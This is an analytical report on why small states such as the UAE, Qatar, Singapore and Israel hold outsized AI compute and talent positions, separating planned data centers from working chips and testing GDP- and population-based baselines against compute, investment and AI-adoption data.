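# Why small states acquire outsized positions in AI compute and talent

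## Which states are meant, and what are compute and talent?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation on the Persian Gulf with about 11.5 million residents, according to the International Monetary Fund. In May 2025, its government and the Trump administration announced a campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the "largest such deployment outside of the US". G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners such as OpenAI and Oracle. Iran attacked the Gulf states in the war that began in February 2026, and the single campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian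 attacks, sources say* (2026). Builders have finished the first two buildings, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

The UAE is the most visible of a few small states that have or are building more AI computing power, or employ more AI specialists, than one would expect from their population and economic output. The other main cases are Qatar, Singapore and Israel. Belgium has slightly more people than the UAE and a larger economy, but it has no comparable project.

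"Outsized" here means large relative to a state's size, so a state can have an outsized position and still be minor beside the United States. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for all other countries, large or small.

### Small states

There is no agreed population limit for small states. Development economists often use 1.5 million people, which would exclude all four. A limit of 10 million would include Qatar and Singapore but narrowly exclude Israel and the UAE. Other writers give no number. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, applies the term to Singapore, Switzerland, Sweden, Finland, Ireland, Denmark and Estonia, among others. On that account,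 these countries all depend on larger powers for security, markets and technology, which leaves them open to coercion. Qatar's neighbors blockaded it in 2017, for example.

This report calls a state small if it has roughly 12 million people or fewer, a cutoff chosen for convenience. Dependence on other countries is arguably a more interesting criterion, but it doesn't separate small states from large ones well in AI, since Germany also relies on American AI chips. The population cutoff also includes Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland, which is useful because any explanation based only on smallness and wealth has to account for them too. Saudi Arabia has three times that limit, but the report includes it as a comparison because its government uses much the same methods as the UAE's.

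The table gives IMF estimates for 2026. The population column is GDP divided by GDP per head, so it can differ slightly from official counts.

| Country | Population (millions) | GDP (billion US$) | GDP per head (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 11.6 | 661 | 57,100 |
| Qatar | 3.2 | 203 | 63,600 |
| Singapore | 6.1 | 668 | 109,100 |
| Israel | 10.3 | 747 | 72,400 |
| Saudi Arabia | 36.7 | 1,343 | 36,600 |
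| Germany | 83.3 | 5,471 | 65,700 |
| United States | 342.8 | 32,642 | 95,200 |

Together the four small states produce about as much as South Korea, or 1.8 percent of world output. The last column shows that output per resident in both the UAE and Qatar is below Germany's. Most residents of both countries are foreign workers, many of them on low wages, which pulls the average down. The two countries stand out for how much wealth the state itself holds and can direct. Much of that wealth is in sovereign wealth funds, state-owned investment funds that governments usually build from oil revenue or from trade and budget surpluses.

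GDP is also a less reliable yardstick for these countries than for Germany. The World Bank put Qatar's 2025 GDP at $223 billion, about a tenth above the IMF's figure for 2026, and notes that the war directly disrupted the country's oil and gas sector. The two institutions may also differ in method. Qatar's ratio of chips to GDP therefore varies by about a tenth depending on which figure is used, even if the number of chips stays the same.

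### Compute

Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running AI models, and it comes from AI chips. An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. An ordinary processor works very fast but takes only a few steps at a time, while graphics processors (GPUs), which companies such as Nvidia first designed to draw images for video games, have thousands of small arithmetic units that work simultaneously. Most AI chips today are GPUs that their makers have adapted for AI.

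Training is the process that sets the parameters. The model makes a prediction about a piece of data, the training software measures the error and nudges the parameters to reduce it, and the cycle repeats. A standard rule of thumb for language models puts the cost at six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

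Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. Ten thousand H100s would finish the training in about 17 days. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so developers prefer to keep them on one site.

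Running a trained model (inference) takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because the parameters no longer change. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes around 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, one thirty-billionth of the number used in training. A handful of chips can serve one user, but a popular model has so many users that inference over its lifetime can take more operations than training did. The chips that serve these users can be in many places, so if the UAE does spread its campus across several sites, the change would probably matter more for training very large models than for selling access to existing ones.

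The same chips can do either job, so a count of chips does not show which one a country is doing. Owners also seldom publish how many chips they have. Electricity is harder to hide, since a large site needs substations and a supplier, and the power connection stays in place when the owner replaces the chips a few years later. So the industry gives the size of a data center in megawatts, the electrical power it can draw at any moment. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) gives 200 megawatts for the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or roughly double that with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so 200 megawatts could power about 140,000 of them. The actual number could be lower, even zero, because a building can have power before its chips are installed.

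Measuring compute in megawatts also lets us compare it with a national grid. At full capacity, the planned campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Where chip counts do exist, they mix old and new models that differ several times over in speed. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power:

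H100-equivalents = sum, over all chip types, of (number of chips × speed of that chip ÷ speed of an H100)

Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's older A100 counts for about 0.3 and its newer B200 for about 2.3, so a country with 10,000 of each has 20,000 chips but about 26,000 H100-equivalents. These ratios depend on which number format the analyst picks, because chips run faster when they store numbers less precisely. They also leave out memory and networking, which often limit actual speed. Differences of 10 or 20 percent between two such estimates therefore mean little.

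### Hosting, owning, using and controlling

News reports often say that a country "has" a certain amount of compute, which can mean at least four things. A state hosts compute when the chips are on its territory. It owns compute when the chips belong to its government, funds or companies. It uses compute when its ministries, firms or researchers run their work on the chips, wherever they are. It controls compute when it can decide who may use the chips and for what, and can enforce that decision.

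Bahrain, a Gulf state of about 1.6 million people, shows that a state can host compute without owning it, choosing who uses it or fully controlling it. It hosts a data center of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon owns the machines and rents them to whichever customers it accepts, Bahraini or not. According to the London think tank Chatham House, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to give access to data they store in other countries. Bahrain can regulate the site, tax it or cut off its electricity, as any government can with a building on its soil. These powers give it some control, mostly to restrict or stop what the site does. Hosting also carries physical risk, since Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged this site and two Amazon data centers in the UAE.

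A state can also own or use compute that it does not host. As part of its deal with Washington, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centers, which can give it a share in the compute there. Britain's AI action plan distinguishes compute that the public sector owns or allocates, privately owned compute in Britain, and compute abroad that the country reaches through foreign partners. In the last case, Britain would use chips that it neither hosts nor owns.

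Even CSET's 75 percent, the share that the United States "controls", is ambiguous in this respect. American companies run data centers all over the world, so a count by location would probably differ from a count by owner.

A state can control some parts of an AI system but not others. CSET calls this "partial sovereignty" and assesses it layer by layer, from energy and chips through data centers and models to applications. Singapore designs no advanced AI chips and uses both American and Chinese cloud companies, but it keeps some control over rules, data and applications, and has built language models for Southeast Asian languages. CSET also describes Chinese firms that sell governments "sovereign" packages, with Chinese models running on hardware inside the buyer's borders. The buyer hosts the whole system but still depends on China for the technology.

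Access to chips is the tightest constraint for small states. Advanced AI chips are mostly American designs, and sales to many foreign buyers require an export license, which is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer. The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China as one of the conditions for access.

### Talent

AI talent means people who research, build or engineer AI systems. They are hard to count because every dataset relies on some trace they leave behind. Suppose three people live in Abu Dhabi. A professor publishes papers on learning theory at the main conferences. An engineer keeps a cluster of ten thousand chips running and has never published anything. A marketing manager has taken a short course and added "machine learning" to her LinkedIn profile. A count of paper authors includes the professor but not the engineer. A count of job titles probably includes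 the engineer. A count of people who list AI skills includes the manager, but includes the other two only if they have filled in a profile. The manager is not AI talent by this definition, and there are likely to be many more people like her than like the professor.

These measures also err in different directions. Paper counts understate the talent in countries whose specialists work at companies that publish little. LinkedIn data overstate it in places with many internationally mobile professionals, such as Dubai and Singapore, because these people have good reason to keep their profiles up to date. If a researcher was raised and trained in another country but now works in the UAE, a count by current workplace gives the UAE full credit, while a count by place of education gives it none.

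The significance of Singapore's official target depends on who counts as AI talent. Its national strategy aims to triple the country's AI talent pool to 15,000, RSIS reports, which implies a starting point of about 5,000. The target is one resident in 400, equivalent to 840,000 people in the United States. Singapore would have by far the world's highest concentration of AI researchers if all 15,000 wrote research papers, but the figure would be unremarkable if it counted everyone who lists an AI skill. It counts working practitioners, a group between those two, so it can be usefully compared with another country's total only if that country counted the same kind of people.

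### Four countries, different strengths

Rankings that reduce everything to one score tend to hide what each of these states is good at. The Global AI Index of 2024, which Chatham House reproduces, covers 83 countries and combines measures of innovation, investment and implementation. It ranked Singapore 3rd, Germany 7th, Israel 9th, Saudi Arabia 14th and the UAE 20th. The UAE's rank looks odd given the Abu Dhabi project, but the index came out before the two governments announced it.

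The Gulf states are strong mainly in capital and compute. Chatham House points to the UAE's cheap electricity and public wealth, and cites a commitment to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure. Qatar also has public wealth, but its GDP is less than a third of the UAE's. Israel's strength is home-grown talent. Its government has long built up technology and cybersecurity hubs, partly for trade and partly for defense, and its AI strategy focuses heavily on security. Singapore combines talent with adoption, meaning how widely people, firms and public bodies use AI. Its government uses AI in healthcare, housing and immigration control, and wants small businesses and individual workers to use it too. Singapore also has compute, with more than 70 data centers by RSIS's count, many of which serve foreign cloud companies and their customers.

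## How large are these positions once plans are separated from working chips?

A data center can be in the news for years before it computes anything. Its backers announce a capacity, then look for money, permits and a grid connection. Builders put up the halls, engineers test the power and cooling under load (commissioning), and technicians install the chips and open them to users. News reports tend to keep repeating the capacity from the first announcement, such as Abu Dhabi's 5 gigawatts.

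### What stands in Abu Dhabi

The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times. Two buildings totaling 200 megawatts are finished, which is a fifth of the cluster and 4% of the campus. Varghese reported in *New update on Stargate UAE* that G42 had no confirmed completion date for anything beyond those two buildings.

The two buildings probably have no chips in regular service yet, though some may already be in place for testing. The developer, G42's subsidiary Khazna, was only starting to commission the buildings in December 2026, according to Telecompaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists the site's current compute as zero on its page *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch updated the page on November 18, 2026, but its latest satellite image was a year old by then, so the zero is weak evidence.

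Epoch expects the buildings to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents when full, at a cost of $7.6 billion, with G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. That is well above the 140,000 actual H100s mentioned earlier because newer chips do more work per watt. The largest known cluster in the world in February 2025, xAI's in Memphis, had 200,000 H100-class chips. The Abu Dhabi site would have somewhat more computing power than that, a little less than two years later.

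Epoch's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028, which now looks early. That estimate assumes builders would start eight more buildings around December 2025 or over the following months. A year later, Khazna was still mobilizing for the next phase. The first two buildings took 18 months from land clearing to completion, so eight more that start in early 2027 would be ready in the second half of 2028 at best.

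Khazna's projects have also tended to run late. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). A 100-megawatt center in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year behind schedule. Khazna was about to deliver it in December 2026, Nagraj reports. Two smaller centers in Abu Dhabi, totaling 60 megawatts, had completion dates in August and December 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*, and one of those dates had replaced an earlier one. A different company plans 200 megawatts in Al Ain but has signed only a framework agreement, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026).

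The UAE has some AI chips in operation. The clearest case is a cloud that Oracle runs for Abu Dhabi's government, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. That is about 4 percent of what the two new buildings should hold, though the country's total is higher because Microsoft also runs AI chips there.

### How the UAE came second in the world

In 2025 TRG Datacenters, a Texas company, published a ranking that did not make these distinctions. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* placed the UAE second, behind the United States, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, 188,000 AI chips and 6,400 megawatts. Articles such as The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025) brought the result to a wide audience.

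Dividing the first number by the second gives the power of the average chip:

23,100,000 ÷ 188,000 ≈ 123 H100-equivalents per chip

No existing chip is powerful enough for 188,000 of them to reach TRG's figure. Nvidia's strongest chip in 2025, the GB300, equals about 2.5 H100s. If all 188,000 chips were GB300s, they would add up to 470,000 H100-equivalents, about a fiftieth of TRG's figure. That figure also exceeds the world's total compute, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

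A unit error would be an obvious suspect, but the source data point to a simpler cause. TRG used a public list of GPU clusters from Epoch AI, which includes planned clusters and labels them as such. The version in Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* contains these four UAE entries, all with the label "Planned":

| Entry | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Chips | Planned date |
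|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 | 20 million | no count | 2030 |
| Stargate UAE, full cluster | 1,000 | 2.5 million | no count | 2029 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 2026 |
| Ajman | 100 | 55,000 | 55,000 | 2025 |
| Sum | 6,300 | 22.8 million | 155,000 | |

The sums are so close to TRG's totals that TRG almost certainly added these rows together. That counts the first 200 megawatts three times, once in its own row, once in the full cluster and once in the campus. It also explains why dividing TRG's performance total by its chip count gives an impossibly powerful chip. The two largest entries add 22.5 million H100-equivalents to the performance total but nothing to the chip count, because nobody knows which chips, or how many, will fill a campus in 2030. Epoch calls its performance figure for the campus a very rough estimate. That figure implies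 about three times as much processing per watt as in the two new buildings, so it depends on chips that did not yet exist.

Saudi Arabia's third place has the same flaw. It is listed with 7.2 million H100-equivalents from 54,000 chips, or about 133 per chip. France, whose planned clusters mostly do have chip counts, has a plausible 2.4 per chip. The ranking also puts China seventh, behind India.

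### The world total

Epoch's own analysis of the list, as of May 2025, gives the United States about three-quarters of world compute and China 15 percent, the same shares CSET gives. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, writes in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that the two countries have 90 percent of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Its footnote cites Epoch's analysis, so the three estimates are probably not independent, and they all have the weaknesses of one dataset.

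The main weakness is coverage. According to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the list captured only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of existing cluster performance in March 2025, and Epoch has since retired it. Epoch considers the overall distribution broadly representative. That seems reasonable for the United States, which has many clusters on the list, but much less so for a country like Israel or Qatar, where one missing cluster could multiply the national total.

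Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If 10 percent of that was outside the United States and China, all other countries together had about 1.6 million. Foreign companies own some of that 1.6 million. By Epoch AI's count of chip owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at that time, including their chips abroad.

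World compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that pace it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Abu Dhabi's two buildings, once full, would hold about half a percent of that, roughly equal to the UAE's share of world output. Such a match is unusual, because the United States has so much compute that almost every other country's share of compute is far below its share of output. Among countries other than the United States and China, the UAE accounts for roughly 1 percent of output and would have about 5 percent of compute from this one site.

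### Money that governments have disclosed

Some comparisons use money, because governments announce budgets more readily than they publish chip counts. CNAS's Sovereign AI Index tracks 185 projects that governments back with substantial public investment and tie to national strategic interests. Infrastructure such as data centers makes up 59 percent of them, AI models 32 percent and datasets 9 percent. An accompanying CNAS article, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), counts 184 projects in 67 countries. The money is far more concentrated than the projects, with the UAE and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment and the ten largest spenders for about 90 percent.

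CNAS warns in its notes that these totals combine announced roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish between them. A government that announces $10 billion and spends nothing can therefore rank above one that has spent $1 billion. The totals also exclude private projects without government backing, which probably makes Singapore's and Israel's positions look smaller than they are.

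Even a working project's budget can be a poor guide to how many chips it has. The index lists a budget of $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi government cloud. Epoch's estimate for Stargate UAE works out at about $30,000 per H100-equivalent, so the cloud's 4,000 or so Blackwell chips should have cost around $300 million. The other nine-tenths presumably pays for software, staff, other government systems or later expansion. The UAE's lead in the index is therefore good evidence of how much its government intends to spend, but weak evidence of how many chips are running.

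### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel

Humain, the AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is the closest parallel to G42. Epoch's list gave 2026 as the planned date for its first phase, a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips (about 45,000 H100-equivalents). Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, still listed Humain's program of up to 600,000 chips among the largest that were announced or being installed in June. Of all the chips of this generation that the firm tracks worldwide, just under 5 percent were in operation and about 80 percent were only announced. The share in operation is probably higher across the whole industry, since the firm had found only 100,000 working chips and Nvidia's sales imply far more. Still, the figures show how few publicly announced programs had reached operation.

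Humain plans to build more than 6 gigawatts in the longer term and says it is on schedule, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. In September 2026 it was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centers. Epoch expects the Abu Dhabi gigawatt to cost $37.9 billion. At that price, $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 megawatts, or a little over 1 percent of Humain's plan. Even if borrowing increased that sum several times over, most of the plan would still be unfunded.

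Qatar started later. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) lists it with the UAE and Saudi Arabia as home to large initiatives by state-backed entities. Qatar's biggest is a $20 billion venture between Qai, owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund, and the Canadian investor Brookfield. If they spent all of it in Qatar, at Abu Dhabi's costs, it would buy about 500 megawatts of capacity. But the partners also plan to invest in other countries, and there seems to be no public count of AI chips running in Qatar today.

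Israel's machines are much smaller than anything the Gulf states have announced, but they are easier to identify. Nvidia, which has a large research operation in Israel, built a supercomputer there called Israel-1 in 2023, with 2,048 H100 chips, mainly for its own use. In 2025 the cloud company Nebius won a government tender for a national supercomputer, which it planned to build with about 4,000 B200 chips. If all of those were installed, the two systems would total about 11,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as the Abu Dhabi government cloud. Only the national machine is meant for general use by Israeli companies and researchers.

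### Singapore's invoices

Nvidia's revenue figures overstate how many AI chips go to Singapore. Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its fiscal year 2025 revenue, nearly $24 billion, to Singapore because it sorted revenue by billing location. Large customers had their invoices sent to Singapore and their chips sent elsewhere. Nvidia put actual shipments to Singapore at less than 2 percent of revenue.

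Nvidia has since begun sorting revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, and its report for the quarter that ended in July 2026 no longer lists Singapore separately (Nvidia, 2026). The report also recalculates the same quarter of 2025. The old method attributed about $10 billion of that quarter's revenue to Singapore, but under the new method all customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only $959 million. At least nine-tenths of the Singapore billings must therefore have gone to companies headquartered in those three places.

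The new method doesn't show where chips end up either. Taiwan now accounts for $27 billion of the quarter's $96.2 billion. This seems to be largely because the manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers have their headquarters there. If Oracle buys chips for Abu Dhabi, they count as American sales. The remaining category, which covers most of the world, including the UAE, Qatar, Singapore and Israel, comes to $1.3 billion.

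Singapore may still have a large number of chips. Two percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $2.6 billion, enough to buy tens of thousands of H100s, although some of the shipments were other products and some may have moved on to other countries. Singapore's data centers were already running in 2024, with a combined capacity of more than 1.4 gigawatts, seven times that of the two new buildings in Abu Dhabi. Most of that capacity serves ordinary computing such as websites, banking and storage. The share that runs AI chips isn't public.

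### Large, large per head, or large on paper

The table compares chip counts with population for the systems that have usable counts. The American figure is three-quarters of Epoch's world total. The other figures are for individual systems, not national totals, so small differences are not meaningful. Germany's figure is for Jupiter, its best-known public supercomputer.

| System | Status | H100-equivalents | Per 1,000 residents |
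|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all compute | running, end of 2025 | 12 million | 35 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | planned, 2028 or later | 2 million | 174 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | commissioning | 253,000 | 22 |
| Humain, first phase | planned for 2026 | 45,000 | 1.2 |
| Germany, Jupiter | running | 24,000 | 0.3 |
| Israel, two supercomputers | one running, one planned at full size | 11,000 | 1.1 |
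| Abu Dhabi government cloud | running | 10,000 | 0.9 |

Only the UAE is close to a position that is large in absolute terms. Its first 200 megawatts would provide about ten times as much compute as Jupiter, enough to matter to a company like OpenAI, and the buildings already exist. The UAE would still have less compute per person than the United States had at the end of 2025. With the full gigawatt, it would have more per person than that, but the United States will have far more compute by 2028.

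Israel's AI compute is large only per person, and only compared with countries like Germany. Its 11,000 H100-equivalents are less than 0.1% of the world total. If Israel has an outsized position in AI, it must come from its talent. Singapore has a lot of data center capacity for its population, about 230 watts per resident. It could well have more AI chips running today than Israel, but there isn't enough public data to confirm this.

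The other 4 gigawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, nearly all of Humain's 6 gigawatts and Qatar's venture are still only plans. They have some value as evidence, because the first 200 megawatts were also only an announcement in May 2025, and the buildings were up 19 months later.

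## What do models based on GDP and population predict, and why do they miss?

Political scientists who need a single number for a state's power mostly use either the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) or plain GDP, according to a codebook from the University of Denver's Korbel School. Neither measure includes anything that would single out the UAE.

### Measures of national power

The political scientist J. David Singer created CINC in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars, according to Wikipedia's *Composite Index of National Capability*. The index is an average of six components, each of them a state's share of the world total:

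CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) ÷ 6

Three of the six indicators count people, so a state with six million residents scores low almost regardless of what else it does. If Singapore doubled its stock of AI chips, its score would hardly change, except through the extra energy the chips used.

Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that gross indicators such as GDP exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. A large population produces a lot, but the country also has to feed, police and look after it. Beckley prefers to measure net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities, and uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a rough substitute. He finds that net measures predict the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years better than gross ones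 do.

The table applies both GDP and Beckley's substitute to the IMF's 2026 estimates, with the United States as 100.

| Country | Population | GDP | GDP × GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 24.3 | 16.8 | 11.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 10.7 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Israel | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Singapore | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qatar | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Beckley's measure helps explain Singapore's position, because it ranks Singapore above Saudi Arabia even though Singapore has half the GDP. It makes the UAE's position harder to explain, because the country's GDP per head is fairly low. Scholars still disagree about how to define and measure power (Lind 2024), and nobody designed these measures to predict where AI chips would go.

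### A baseline with two inputs

A regression can use the same ingredients more flexibly:

log(AI measure) = a + b·log(GDP) + c·log(population)

The AI measure can be chips, investment or any other quantity measured by country. The coefficient b is the percentage by which the measure rises when GDP is 1 percent higher and population stays the same, and c is the percentage by which it rises when population is 1 percent higher and GDP stays the same. With b = 1 and c = 0, the measure is proportional to GDP. With b = 2 and c = −1, the formula becomes Beckley's GDP × GDP per head, which equals GDP² ÷ population.

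None of these authors offers GDP and population alone as a forecast of AI capability. The model is best treated as a baseline, a statement of what one would expect from a country's size if nothing else mattered. What it misses is the residual:

residual = log(observed) − log(predicted) = log(observed ÷ predicted)

With natural logarithms, a residual of 0 means the prediction was right, +0.7 means the country has twice as much as predicted, and −0.7 means half.

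There are too few national chip counts to estimate the coefficients for compute. If we instead set b to 1 and c to 0, and choose a so that the predictions add up to the world total, each country's predicted share of world compute equals its share of world GDP. In the next table, the world total is Epoch's figure of 16 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. For later years, we assume it keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022.

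| Case | Share of GDP | Share of compute | Observed ÷ predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, end of 2025 | 26% | 75% | 2.9 | +1.1 |
| Germany, Jupiter alone | 4.3% | 0.15% | 0.03 | −3.4 |
| UAE, government cloud alone | 0.52% | 0.06% | 0.12 | −2.1 |
| UAE, planned 1 GW, if full at end of 2027 | 0.52% | 1.1% | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| UAE, planned 1 GW, if full at end of 2028 | 0.52% | 0.35% | 0.7 | −0.4 |

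The baseline predicts too little compute for some large states and too much for others. The United States has almost three times the compute that its GDP predicts, while Germany has far less. The German figure is a minimum, since cloud companies also run AI chips in the country. But to match the prediction, Germany would need about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 29 supercomputers the size of Jupiter, and all countries outside the United States and China together had only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Germany's total is therefore almost certainly below the prediction.

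The UAE's position is less certain. To reach the predicted level, it would need about 84,000 H100-equivalents, eight times what the government cloud has. Microsoft's chips in the country could close part of that gap, but there is no evidence that the UAE's operating compute was above the predicted level at the end of 2025.

How the planned gigawatt compares with the prediction depends on how much compute the rest of the world adds before the site is full. Its two million H100-equivalents would be an eighth of the 2025 world total, 24 times the prediction. If world compute keeps growing at its recent pace, a delay from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028 would move the site from above the prediction to below it. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the site would still be at about 1.5 times the prediction at the end of 2028.

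The choice of comparison group matters even more, because American compute raises the prediction for every other country. If we leave out the United States and China and set a from the remaining countries, the UAE accounts for roughly 1 percent of their output. The model then predicts that it has about 16,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than the government cloud alone has. Germany's prediction falls to about 130,000, and Jupiter alone has a fifth of that. The full gigawatt at the end of 2028 would be about three and a half times the UAE's prediction, even with 3.3-fold growth.

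A fitted regression would behave more like this second version, because it would count each country once and the United States would be one data point among many. So it's reasonable to call the UAE an emerging outlier among ordinary countries, though it may never be one when measured against a world total that is three-quarters American.

### The same test with private investment

National data on private AI investment are better. Stanford HAI puts the 2025 world total at $344.7 billion, including $285.9 billion in the United States, $3.9 billion in Germany, $3.6 billion in Israel and $1.8 billion in Singapore. On the proportional baseline, the United States received 3.2 times its predicted amount, Israel 1.8 times, Singapore almost exactly the predicted amount, and Germany about a quarter of it.

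The UAE isn't among the top 15 countries for 2025, so it received less than $1 billion, at most about half the predicted amount. These figures cover private financing of AI companies and exclude government-backed funding, which makes up much of the Gulf's AI money. The shortfall therefore probably reflects how the UAE invests more than how much it invests.

Israel's result isn't due to a single good year. Its AI companies raised $18.5 billion from 2013 to 2025, more than Germany's $17.2 billion, though Israel's economy is about a seventh the size. AI companies in the UAE raised $4.2 billion over the same period.

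### What income explains

Income predicts how many people use AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, estimated the share of working-age people who use AI tools in 147 economies. They found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with GDP per head, where 1 would mean that countries rank in the same order on both measures. Most rich countries fell between 25 and 45 percent. The UAE and Singapore were far above that range, while the United States and Denmark had lower AI use than their GDP per head would predict.

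Microsoft, where Misra and colleagues work, has continued the series:

| Share of people aged 15–64 using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The first-quarter figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The second-quarter figures for the UAE, Singapore and the world come from a report by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), and the US figure comes from a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

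Stanford HAI's text gives the UAE's figure for late 2025 as 54 percent when it cites the UAE and Singapore (61 percent) as examples of countries that outpace their income. The 54 is almost certainly an error, because Stanford HAI's chart and the original Microsoft report (2026) both show 64 percent. Either figure supports the same conclusion.

Misra and colleagues don't publish the coefficients of their trend line, so we can only estimate how far a country is from it, using the range for rich countries. In the first half of 2025, the UAE had between 1.3 and 2.4 times the share of a typical rich country. Qatar, with a similar GDP per head, was at 35.7 percent, well inside the range, so oil wealth alone doesn't explain the UAE's lead.

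To estimate AI use in each country, Microsoft starts with the share of its Windows users who visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. It multiplies this by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, then scales the result up for phones. Where few users share their data with Microsoft, as in parts of Europe, it mixes the country's figure with the global average. If 40 percent of a country's Windows users use AI, the global average is 20 percent, and users share data at half the average rate, the estimate becomes 30 percent. This probably understates AI use in some European countries and so widens the UAE's lead over them.

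The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) divides each country's share of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.57. Across countries, 1 percent more GDP per working-age person was associated with 0.7 percent more Claude use per person.

That coefficient puts Israel and Singapore in the wrong order. Singapore's GDP per resident is about 1.5 times Israel's, so the coefficient predicts about a third more Claude use per person in Singapore (1.5 to the power of 0.7 is 1.33). The predicted difference is somewhat smaller per working-age person, because children make up more of Israel's population. Israel actually used 50% more than Singapore.

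In a later edition, Anthropic (2026) wrote that uneven adoption "remains well-explained by GDP per capita". Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, re-analyzed the company's data for 114 countries and disagreed. He split them into three equal groups by income:

| Group | Extra Claude use per person for 1% more GDP per head |
|---|---|
| Low income | 0.76% |
| Middle income | 0.44% |
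| High income | 0.63% |
| All countries | 0.69% |

Anthropic's 95 percent interval for the overall coefficient on income is 0.61 to 0.77, which excludes the middle-income figure. When Strauss allowed the relationship to differ between groups, the interval widened to 0.33 to 0.74. He found a lot of variation among rich countries that income doesn't explain. Israel uses about three times as much Claude as its income predicts, while the Gulf states use less than predicted.

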